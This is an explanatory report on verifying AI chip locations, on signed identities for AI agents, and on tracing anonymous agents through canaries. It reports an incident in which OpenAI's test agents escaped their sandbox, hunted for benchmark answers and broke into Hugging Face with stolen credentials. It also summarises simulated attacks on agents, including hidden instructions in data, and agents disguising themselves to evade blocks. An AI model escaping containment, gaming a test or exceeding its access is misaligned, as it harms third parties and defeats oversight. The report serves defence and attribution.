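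A fast answer is therefore evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a chip at either a short or a long distance. IAPS recommends a firm cut-off time, after which the verifier concludes only that it can't rule out the chip being in a restricted country. An extremely slow answer may mean the chip could be anywhere in the world, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests treating this as a warning sign in itself.

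Honest owners will sometimes give slow answers too, because internet traffic rarely follows a straight line. IAPS traced data from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km apart, along a route of 11,050 km that passed through Stockholm twice. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took an average of 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. At 100 km per millisecond, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

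IAPS gives a more useful example using real ping times between data centres. A Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the one-way time is 4.665 ms. A signal in fibre can travel at most 933 km in that time, so IAPS concludes that the chip is not in China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time is 24.24 ms and the limit is 4,848 km, so the chip could be in China and someone should investigate.

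The Tokyo chip passes by less than 30 km, because the nearest corner of China, by the borders with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would raise the limit to about 1,400 km, which would include part of China. A landmark in Tokyo would settle the matter, so how close landmarks are to the chips matters more than how many there are.

Verifiers can also calibrate the system to local conditions. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a procedure in which landmarks ping one another across known distances. Verifiers then draw a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below and use it to convert times into distances. This makes the circles smaller, but they are no longer a physical limit, so a circle may exclude the chip's real location if the signal takes an unusually direct route. The document therefore recommends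 comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only after repeated suspicious results.

### Tests on real GPUs

A prototype already exists for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" but successful, and Transformer reports that it used Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, to provide the landmarks. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks rather than build them. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the CAIS Action Fund, also cites working H100 prototypes and says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. None of these sources reports how far the prototype's estimates were from the chip's true position, so they show that the exchange works but not how accurate it is.

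Alpay and Alpay (2026) give more detailed results in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They wanted to check a cloud provider's claims from inside a rented machine, without access to the GPU's built-in keys. They identified GPUs by patterns in their memory delays and located them separately by timing signals to and from computers at known places.

In the first run, the provider said the machine was in Sofia, Bulgaria. The researchers obtained times from 30 of 48 reference points and tested the real site against a list of false ones. They report accepting Sofia and rejecting 9 of 11 false locations, including New York, Mumbai and Tokyo. Their detailed results list only ten false locations, and only Reykjavik passed, so the true score may be nine out of ten. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, large enough to cover much of Europe, so the test would not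 have detected a chip smuggled to a neighbouring country.

They then tested a rented Nvidia B200 using 169 measuring points around the world. They discarded one point that reported a time physically impossible for its registered position, presumably because the registration was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations. The nearest point received its answer in 0.79 ms, which gave a circle of 79 km. For an older V100 GPU, the nearest useful point was farther away and the error grew to 270 km, but the test still rejected all 11.

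The improvement came from having measuring points nearby. The runs are weaker evidence about cheating, because no host tried to deceive the researchers. The B200's machine didn't respond to ordinary pings, so the researchers timed replies from an open network port, which belongs to the server rather than the GPU. The memory-delay pattern identified the GPU in a separate measurement. A signed answer within the timed exchange would tie the GPU to the location more firmly.

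Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test that would address some of this. The company would build the system, and a government-funded institute would choose the attacks without showing the company its attack plan. To pass, the system would have to detect, among other things, that someone had moved the GPUs. The proposal includes publishing negative results.

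### Satellite positioning

GPS can locate a receiver to within about 3 metres under good conditions, far more precisely than any of the methods above. But its signals are weak and often can't get through a data centre's walls, and the metal and radio interference around the racks make reception worse.

An owner could put an antenna on the roof, but the receiver would report the antenna's position, and the verifier would still need to know that the chip was at the other end of the cable. Ordinary civilian GPS signals also have no signature, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites a demonstration of this with equipment that cost about $200, and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

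Phone networks and Wi-Fi can also give a position, but the chip would usually need an extra antenna and the owner could feed it false signals. Signed satellite signals are more promising. The anonymous paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests supplementing timing with signed signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, at sites near a border, where timing alone may not be precise enough. The owners would have to agree to install antennas.

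### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's own reporting system is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The company announced the project in December 2025, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release the following May. Customers choose whether to install it.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. (It is ordinary monitoring software and has nothing to do with AI agents.) NVIDIA says that the program collects data from the server, its GPUs, the links between the GPUs and the network, and streams it to Nvidia's cloud service. The data includes:

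- power use and temperature
- how busy the GPUs and their memory are
- hardware errors and faults in the connections
- versions and settings of drivers and firmware

The agent can read this information but can't change the machine's settings. Its code is public, so a customer can see what it sends. The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can receive an alert when, say, a GPU overheats or sits idle.

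A separate integrity check runs every day, or whenever the customer asks. The agent has the GPU attest to its firmware and configuration, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so the check can help with export controls only when combined with a location measurement.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it can attest only the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to TechInformed, US prosecutors have been pursuing schemes to smuggle two Hopper models, the H100 and H200. The restriction doesn't seem to come from the hardware, because NVIDIA has described Hopper as having a built-in root of trust and an attested start-up process. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that NVIDIA planned to offer its location feature on Blackwell first and was looking at options for older chips.

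### What Nvidia has disclosed about location

Neither NVIDIA's December 2025 announcement nor the company's technical introduction to the finished product explains how the software would determine where a GPU is. Both describe "compute zones", which are groups of machines enrolled under the same physical or cloud location. A zone appears to be a label chosen at enrolment. If so, moving a server to another country wouldn't change the label unless something else detected the move.

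The description of the timing method comes from news reports. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could show which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* adds, also from Reuters, that the software times communication between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers and estimates location about as precisely as ordinary internet services do. Nvidia had not formally confirmed this to Tom's Hardware, though Avellar and Grunewald treat it as confirmed. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* attributes to Nvidia the vaguer explanation that location comes from network data and system configuration rather than GPS.

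Timing is therefore probably part of the method. Nvidia's two posts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge it:

- whether the GPU signs the timed answer, or the software on the server replies for it
- how many servers do the timing, and where they are
- whether the result is a maximum distance or a best guess
- how often the estimate names the wrong country
- what happens when a chip stops reporting

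Whether the server's software gives the timed reply matters most. If it does, the measurement locates the server, and the daily integrity check shows only that a genuine GPU answered at some point that day. Nvidia now plans to require some foreign cloud providers to verify location with its software, so these details will affect not only customers who want a dashboard but also providers that must use it.

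### Chips in transit, in storage or offline

Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based verification begins only once a chip is installed and connected, so it misses shipping and warehousing, when much of the alleged smuggling happened. A smuggler who diverts a new server has no earlier answers to fake and no reason to connect it to a landmark.

The registry can still help if it sets a deadline for each chip's first response. Suppose every chip had to respond from its registered address within 90 days of delivery. In the Super Micro case, the servers that had allegedly gone to China would have missed the deadline. Some honest buyers would miss it too, because chips often arrive before a building has power. Someone would have to check their reasons, and the obvious way would be an inspection.

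The hidden trackers that US authorities put in some shipments cover part of this gap. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report, sourced to two people with direct knowledge, that officials chose shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. A tracker with its own battery and radio can report from a lorry or a warehouse while the chip is switched off.

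A tracker shows only its own location, so it matters whether officials hid it in the packaging or inside a server. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly left their original boxes, so a tracker in that packaging might have stayed in the warehouse and made the shipment look normal. A tracker inside a server would have travelled with it until somebody found it or the battery ran out. Tracking selected shipments also provides no information about the others, so trackers are better for investigating a suspicious buyer than for keeping track of every chip.

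Some installed chips never connect to the internet. A company may keep a cluster offline for security, or its firewall may block the landmarks' messages. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring owners to open a path through the firewall and report resales and retirements. For a cluster that has to stay offline, the remaining choices are inspections and trusted certification.

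A smuggler can also disconnect a chip on purpose. Training an AI model requires fast links between the chips in a cluster, but it doesn't require exchanging messages with a landmark in another country. So the system will usually show that a chip which answered from Malaysia last week has stopped answering, and will seldom show a chip answering from China.

### Sites near a border

Near a border, even a fast and genuine answer may not be precise enough to show which country a chip is in. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need an answer in less than 1 ms if the signal travels over fibre, or less than two-thirds of a millisecond if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. If signing or routing added 1 ms, the landmark could not rule out Kaliningrad in either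 case.

The main remedy is closer landmarks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that timing can be very precise if the landmark is very close to the device. The B200's 0.79 ms response shows that such short times are possible on the public internet, though that measurement didn't include a signature from the GPU. In Gdansk, the landmark would ideally be in the same data centre as the chips or next door, with a direct connection through as little equipment as possible. The anonymous *Location Verification for AI Chips* says Taiwan and South Korea also need dense coverage because chips could be smuggled across their nearby borders with restricted countries.

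### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, CSET judged that ping-based verification, with physical inspections to follow up leads, was the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. It ranked the method above other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video. It also expected ping-based verification to scale better than physical inspections.

CSET's four criteria help explain the ranking. Timing is more verifiable than inventory software because an outsider can check a chip's signed and timed answer, while the software may only repeat what the owner entered. Timing is much less accurate than GPS but often accurate enough to tell one country from another. It is also more secure, because it is harder to fake than GPS or a video feed. Its clearest advantage is repeatability, because a landmark can query the same chip every day without anyone unplugging it, which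 a mail-in inspection can't do.

Avellar and Grunewald are more generous, rating delay-based verification as highly effective, the same rating they give on-site visits. They also describe several ways around it and accept that it can't locate a chip in transit. A medium rating would fit those limits better, at least until someone publishes a test against a person determined to cheat.

CSET itself warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects the method to give investigators some leads and raise smugglers' costs somewhat. When a chip stops responding, BIS has the address and date of its last response, and someone still has to go there and look.

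## Checking an agent's signed identity on contact

Somebody has to give an AI agent its private key, whereas a GPU leaves the factory with one inside it. Whoever checks the agent also needs to know where to find the matching public key. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, specifies how agents that visit websites can sign their requests and where their providers should publish the public keys.

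### A signed request to a shop

Suppose an agent wants to buy a kettle from an online shop that has never dealt with it before. Under the current draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the check works like this:

1. Key creation. The company that provides the agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key where the agent's software can use it.
2. Publication. The company puts the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard location on its own website.
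3. Signing. The agent's software adds three headers, or lines of information, to its request. One gives the address of the key directory. Another lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and a fingerprint of the key. The third contains the signature.
4. Verification. The shop fetches the key directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and finds the key with that fingerprint. It then checks the signature and the dates. A company that filters traffic for the shop, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead.
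5. Decision. The request comes out as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that the shop couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the key directory was offline. The shop then follows its own rules on whether to admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it.

The shop identifies the agent by the address of the key directory, so the company can replace its keys without becoming a stranger again.

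Under the draft, a signature must cover the shop's domain name and the address of the key directory, but it can leave out the page and the contents of the order. Someone who copied a signature that omitted both could attach it to an order for fifty kettles from the same shop, and it would pass until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

An agent that spends money should therefore also sign the page address and a digest of the order, a short value that changes if anyone edits the order. The shop can also refuse the first request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce. That would make the exchange a challenge and response, but the protocol doesn't require this step.

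### Status and adoption

The underlying method for signing web requests became an IETF standard in February 2024. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) told the IETF's HTTP group about two drafts that applied it to bots. The Web Bot Auth working group adopted a combined version, whose authors work at Cloudflare and Google, on 1 September 2026. That version is still a draft and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless it is updated.

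Working software already exists. Meunier and Major list signing tools in several programming languages and add-ons for two common web servers, Apache and Caddy. According to Xu and Li's *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare has a programme for recognising signed agents. *The new reality of automated traffic*, from Akamai, another large company that filters web traffic, describes the same sequence of publishing a key, signing and verifying.

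Few agents signed their requests at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent did. Seven of the agents published stable names and network addresses that a site could check. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. These figures are almost a year old, so more agents may sign now.

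The index counts products, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of agents' requests that are signed. Such a figure would be hard to produce because nobody knows how many requests agents make in total. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare found bots made up 57.4% of web-page traffic in the week to 5 June 2026, but much of that came from crawlers collecting training data. Fortune (2026) points out that bot detectors can count only bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern. They miss agents that use a browser much as a person would, and these agents are probably the least likely to sign their requests.

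Many companies can't tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents share one key, the company's logs may not show which of them placed an order.

### What an agent ID can hold

Web Bot Auth identifies a service. If every customer's agent signs with the service's key, the shop learns which company to contact but not which customer sent the agent.

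Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID that could hold more detail. At a minimum, it would contain a unique identifier for one agent instance. It could also include:

- Certifications, which are claims about the instance by its user, its deployer or an outside auditor. They might cover which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval or how it handles sensitive information.
- A binding to a legal person, meaning a human or company that can answer for the agent. Someone first has to verify that person's identity and then link it to the instance or its actions.

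In the kettle example, the ID might show that this instance is allowed to spend up to £50 without approval. An intermediary could hold the customer's name and disclose it only if the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

An ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators if it split a harmful task among them. Ordinary login tokens are less useful for tracing because each one works with a single service, so investigators can't use them to connect an agent's activity across services.

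A certification is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate. Even an accurate certification can go out of date, as a list of an agent's tools does when someone adds another.

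IDs also create some risk for their users, since attackers could use a leaked log to find agents worth hijacking. And the first operators to adopt IDs will gain little, because a shop can't use an ID until it can recognise it.

### Who issues an identity and who can revoke it

Developers have several other ways to identify agents. In A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents work together, an Agent Card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. SPIFFE gives running programs short-lived certificates, mostly inside an organisation's own systems. The holder of a decentralised identifier creates it from a public key, and other parties can then issue signed credentials about the holder.

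| Identity | Who issues it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key | The company that provides the agent | The same company, by removing the key from its directory |
| Signed Agent Card | The agent's provider | The provider, by replacing the card or withdrawing its signing key |
| SPIFFE certificate | An authority that the organisation runs | The authority, by not renewing the certificate |
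| Decentralised identifier | The holder | The holder |
| Credential attached to a decentralised identifier | An outside party, such as an auditor | The party that issued it |

Revocation can be slow. When a company removes a Web Bot Auth key, shops may keep accepting it until their saved copies of the key directory expire, which would take up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. A stolen SPIFFE certificate soon expires by itself.

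The more serious problem for a shop is that the party it wants to check creates most of these identities. A GPU's owner can't simply give the chip a new identity, because Nvidia issues its certificate, but an operator can give an agent a new decentralised identifier whenever the old one gets a bad reputation. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that attackers can do this at negligible cost.

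Credentials from outside parties are more useful here. An auditor that finds a problem can revoke the credential it issued by recording the revocation in a public registry, which Ramil and colleagues say is usually a blockchain. The operator can still create a new identifier, but would again have to persuade an auditor to vouch for it.

SPIFFE works well inside a company, where the authority can inspect a program before giving it a certificate. A shop outside the company would first need a reason to trust that authority. The IETF's web protocol has a similar problem, since it has no central authority. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a registry of signing agents, but an entry there wouldn't show that an agent was honest.

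### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the parts of the request it covers. Combined with the key directory, it also shows that whoever controls the directory's web address accepts the key as their own. Meunier and Major say the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

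A signed identity is not evidence of good behaviour, because an operator can sign a fraudulent order as easily as an honest one. A shop can block the operator's address afterwards, but the operator can abandon it and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

A signature also doesn't show which model the agent is using. A signature on crabby-rathbun's requests could have stayed valid each time the agent's operator switched models.

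A valid agent identity doesn't prove that a model is using it, since Xu and Li point out that an ordinary script can use one too. They suggest testing for a model by generating a long passage with random details and asking the client a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Passing would show that a model had answered the question, but a script could pay to have a model answer it and do everything else itself.

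A signature also doesn't show that the agent is following its owner's instructions, because a hijacked agent keeps signing with the right key.

The same uncertainty arises when one agent passes a task to another. In Meunier and Major's example, an agent uses a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request to a shop. The shop can confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth, the usual system for giving software limited access to an account, handles one such handoff well but not a chain of them.

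### A simulation of fourteen attacks

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested how much identity checks contribute to security. They built a simulated federation of eight organisations whose agents handled student records, and attacked two of them in 14 ways. They ran each attack three times for every combination of five wordings and five models, for a total of 75 trials per attack.

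The researchers started with no defences and added four checks in turn. The identity check required a request signed with a key, and the certificate check required a certificate from an organisation in the federation. Attestation compared the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. Policy rules then checked each attempt to read or change a database.

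This table gives the percentage of attempts stopped for eight of the attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Identity only | All four checks | Check that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key | 20% | 100% | 100% | Identity |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 56% | 100% | Certificate |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 37% | 100% | Certificate |
| Replacement of the model | 0% | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
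| Repeat of an old transaction | 15% | 13% | 75% | Policy |
| Unauthorised order to another organisation | 15% | 19% | 71% | Policy |
| Hidden instructions in data | 51% | 53% | 52% | None |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 21% | 32% | None |

Across all 14 attacks, identity alone raised the average from 43% to 49%. Almost all of that gain came from the outsider attack, where an 80-point improvement added 5.7 points to the overall average. Nguyen and Husain treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, so the small changes elsewhere in the identity column are probably noise too.

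The outsider result is also weaker than it looks, because the outsider had no key and the check rejects every request without one. An attacker who created a key would pass the identity check and fail only at the certificate check. On the open web, anyone can create and publish a key, so a shop that accepted every valid signature would let this attacker in.

The model replacement better illustrates what an identity check can't detect. The substitute model worked normally and the agent's key didn't change, so nothing looked wrong until attestation compared the model with the approved one. But the agent's own host supplied the measurements, and the prototype had no equivalent of the key inside a GPU, so a dishonest host could report the approved model while running another.

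With all four checks, the overall average rose to 84%, while legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before (92%, compared with 91%). The researchers inferred some of the results for three attacks from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the average rose from 40% to 80%.

The simulation ran in a single process, so no signature crossed a network. Nguyen and Husain argue that a thief with a certificate but no private key would fail, but they didn't test this. Four of the five models that judged the results were also among those under test. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so the rates that depended on a model refusing an attack are weak evidence about current agents. Those rates also varied by model, with hidden instructions always working on two models but failing 93% of the time on another. The checks on keys and certificates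 run in ordinary code and should depend much less on the model.

### Refusing an agent doesn't trace it

A shop can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs either. It first has to work out which visitors are agents, from the names they declare or from how they behave.

Many sites already refuse agents by name. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name their software declared (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Of these sites, 21% refused the software as ChatGPT-User, 5.7% as an unknown bot, and 0.5% as the Firefox browser. Most of the sites that refused AI fetchers hadn't disallowed them in robots.txt, the file where sites publish their rules for bots.

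Agents seem to get into more sites when they can prove their identity. The researchers asked Anthropic's real page fetcher to visit 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. It sent the same name as the imitation but came from one of Anthropic's published network addresses. The experiment didn't test signatures, but it suggests that many sites object to an unproven name rather than to the agent itself. Chen and colleagues argue that signatures would let smaller operators prove who they are without owning a block of addresses.

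Lying is easier than signing, however. When the refused software claimed to be Chrome, 61% of the refusals disappeared on a university network and 69% on a home connection. Strict sites therefore give operators a reason to disguise their agents as well as a reason to sign. Some companies seem to have disguised theirs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers from Perplexity, an AI search company, evading blocks. Amazon also threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself.

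Large platforms have the best chance of changing this, because an agent that can't use them is worth less to its owner. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to the identity checks that ride-hailing and delivery companies run on their workers, which make customers more willing to use those services. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a competing IETF draft, warns that identifying every bot could harm the open web. Anonymous authentication might help a shop control abuse, but it would do little to help find an agent's operator.

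Refusing an unsigned agent protects the site but doesn't identify the agent's operator. If GitHub had required signatures, crabby-rathbun's operator could have published a key on an anonymously registered website or taken the agent to a platform that didn't require signatures. Shambaugh would still have needed another way to find out whose agent it was.

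## Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They logged in with Hugging Face users' credentials, so the accounts led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Nine days passed before anyone connected the break-in to OpenAI.

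### How two investigations met

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and looked for answers to the exercises. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with METR, another AI safety organisation, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200.

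Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline of the attack and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agents used or whether that model ran on a vendor's machines or the attacker's own.

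OpenAI knew about a different part of the agents' activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted it to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 17 July, after learning of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, another alert revealed unusual activity involving Artifactory. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs, but still had no reason to link them to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

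OpenAI's responders found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models had carried out the intrusion.

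The credentials the agents stole from Hugging Face were distinctive strings, which later appeared in files that OpenAI could search. Finding them was partly luck, because OpenAI discovered the files only after an alert about its own systems. Chocron and colleagues propose deliberately leaving such strings for an agent to take.

### From the canary to the account

The method uses canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content placed where an agent will read them so that the model vendor can later find them in its logs. An agent that relies on a hosted model has to send the vendor any content the model will process. If the agent passes a canary to the model, the canary is recorded in the log of a particular account.

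The procedure has five steps:

1. Placement. An authority acting for the victim works out what the agent reads. It chooses canaries at random, keeps the choice secret and places them in that material.
2. Timing. The authority notes when the agent read the canaries.
3. Request. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. The window allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
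4. Search. Each vendor checks the inputs of every session that was active in the window. A session is one conversation or one attempt at a task. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough of the canaries.
5. Result. The vendor can warn, slow down or suspend the account, or pass the match to the authority for an investigation or legal process.

Placing a canary is easy if the agent answers messages or phone calls, because the authority can talk to it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's servers will probably try the next one, so the authority could leave a file containing a canary there and have the server record when the agent opens it. A wrong prediction doesn't incriminate anyone, because a canary that no agent reads produces no match.

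Chocron and colleagues explain why a victim's other leads usually fail to identify who is running an agent. An internet address identifies at best a hosting company, and an agent can change addresses. The account it uses on a platform may be a throwaway. The agent's timing and vocabulary may show that it is software, but not which of a vendor's customers is running it. A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output, identifies the model but not the customer, because a vendor's customers all share the same models. A court can order a vendor to disclose a customer's account, but investigators first need to know which vendor to ask and roughly which session was involved.

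### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text canary is a string such as a random identifier, a filename or a case number. The vendor searches only for that string. Any passage works if it is long enough and no other session in the window contains it, so the authority may not have to plant anything.

Shambaugh's comment rejecting crabby-rathbun's contribution could have been such a passage. The agent evidently read it, because it replied. An authority could have sent the main vendors the comment and the time it was posted, and asked whose account had submitted that text. The operator was switching between several providers, so the authority would have had to ask them all, but a single match would have been enough to find an account. But the page was public, so somebody else's agent might have read the same comment within the window. A website can avoid this problem by showing each visitor a different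 string.

A search for a canary's exact text can fail because ordinary processing may change or remove that text. A phone agent's speech recognition may mishear a reference code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries that rely on meaning instead of exact wording, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the kind of organisation a web page seems to belong to. These traits often survive a summary or a translation. The vendor detects them with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each trait.

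Many callers are angry, so one trait is not enough to identify a caller. The authority instead draws $k$ traits from a longer list and uses all of them, and the vendor reports a match if it finds at least $m$ of the $k$. With a list of 30 traits and $k = 5$, there are 142,506 possible combinations.

The choice of $m$ is a trade-off. Suppose the classifier finds each planted trait with probability $p$, and finds the same trait in an unrelated session with probability $q$. If the traits are independent, the probability of matching a marked session is

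$$P = \sum_{i=m}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i},$$

and putting $q$ in place of $p$ gives the probability of a false match. The table uses made-up values of $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, with five traits.

| Traits needed ($m$) | Marked session matches | Unrelated session matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

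Requiring a match on all five traits nearly eliminates false matches but misses the right session two times in five, because a single missed trait rules it out. Requiring only three works much better. Real traits aren't independent, since a page that looks like a shop is also likely to have a catalogue, so the actual rates have to be measured in experiments.

### Tests on three kinds of agent

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries on agents that chat, read web pages and attack computer systems.

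For the chat agents, the researchers generated 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each. A language model rewrote some of the human's messages to include writing habits from a list of 30. The researchers detected the habits with a classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They counted false matches in about 180,000 unmarked conversations.

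The test for web agents used 10,000 real web pages, marked by adding traits from a list of 28, such as those of a government site, a local business or a photo gallery. A text classifier then looked for these traits in the marked pages and in about 200,000 unmarked ones.

The cyber agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, and tried to solve 15 web-hacking challenges that the researchers had built. The pages it attacked contained traits from the web list. The researchers had only 150 unmarked sessions for counting false matches.

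Exact-text canaries worked very well when nobody tried to remove them. The vendor's search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in the hacking challenges. On the web, the main risk was that a canary would be lost before it reached the model. Simple text-extraction tools kept almost all of the visible canaries the researchers report, and extraction by a language model kept each of them more than 60% of the time. Those figures cover only the best 8 of 30 canaries, so a poorly chosen one would do worse.

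The results for canaries carried by meaning depend on $k$ and $m$. The last column applies the measured false-match rate to a vendor with 100,000 active sessions in the window.

| Agent | Traits placed ($k$) | Traits needed ($m$) | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Chat | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
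| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| Web | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Cyber | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Cyber | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

The detection rates are high, but a vendor can't suspend 1,500 accounts to stop one agent. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a ranked list for an abuse team to review. Even the strictest chat setting would put about 200 unrelated sessions on that list and miss the right one about a fifth of the time.

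The authority could shorten the list by repeating the search with fresh canaries and keeping only the accounts that match every time. If errors in different rounds were independent, three rounds at the first chat setting would leave less than one false match in 100,000 sessions, and the right account would match in all three about 90% of the time. In practice, accounts with long and varied sessions would probably match by chance more than once. The authority would also need to reach the agent three times.

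Some of the detection rates may be too high. The marked web and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find traits in, and the researchers didn't run a comparison with equal lengths. In the cyber test, they discarded any rewritten page in which the classifier found none of the planted traits. That test was also small, since the 96.4% appears to be 27 sessions out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 99%.

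### What a search costs the vendor

The vendor searches only the sessions that were active in the window, so the amount of computing depends on how many there were, not on the size of its archive. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 web documents, the time for an exact-text search grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text as tokens took about half as long as searching it letter by letter. The work is easy to divide among many computers, but the researchers didn't test the method at the scale of a large vendor, which would have far more sessions to search.

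Searching by meaning takes more computation, because a classifier has to score every session. A vendor can save some of that computation by using activations that its model has already computed, as some vendors do for safety checks. But it would have to keep the activations until the request arrived, and Chocron and colleagues envisage storing them only briefly. An authority that asked after they were deleted would have to rely on the logged text.

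### Operators who try to avoid it

An operator can use software to filter or rewrite an agent's input before it reaches the model. Exact-text canaries don't reliably survive this, so they are mainly useful when the operator isn't hiding, such as when an agent has gone wrong without anyone noticing.

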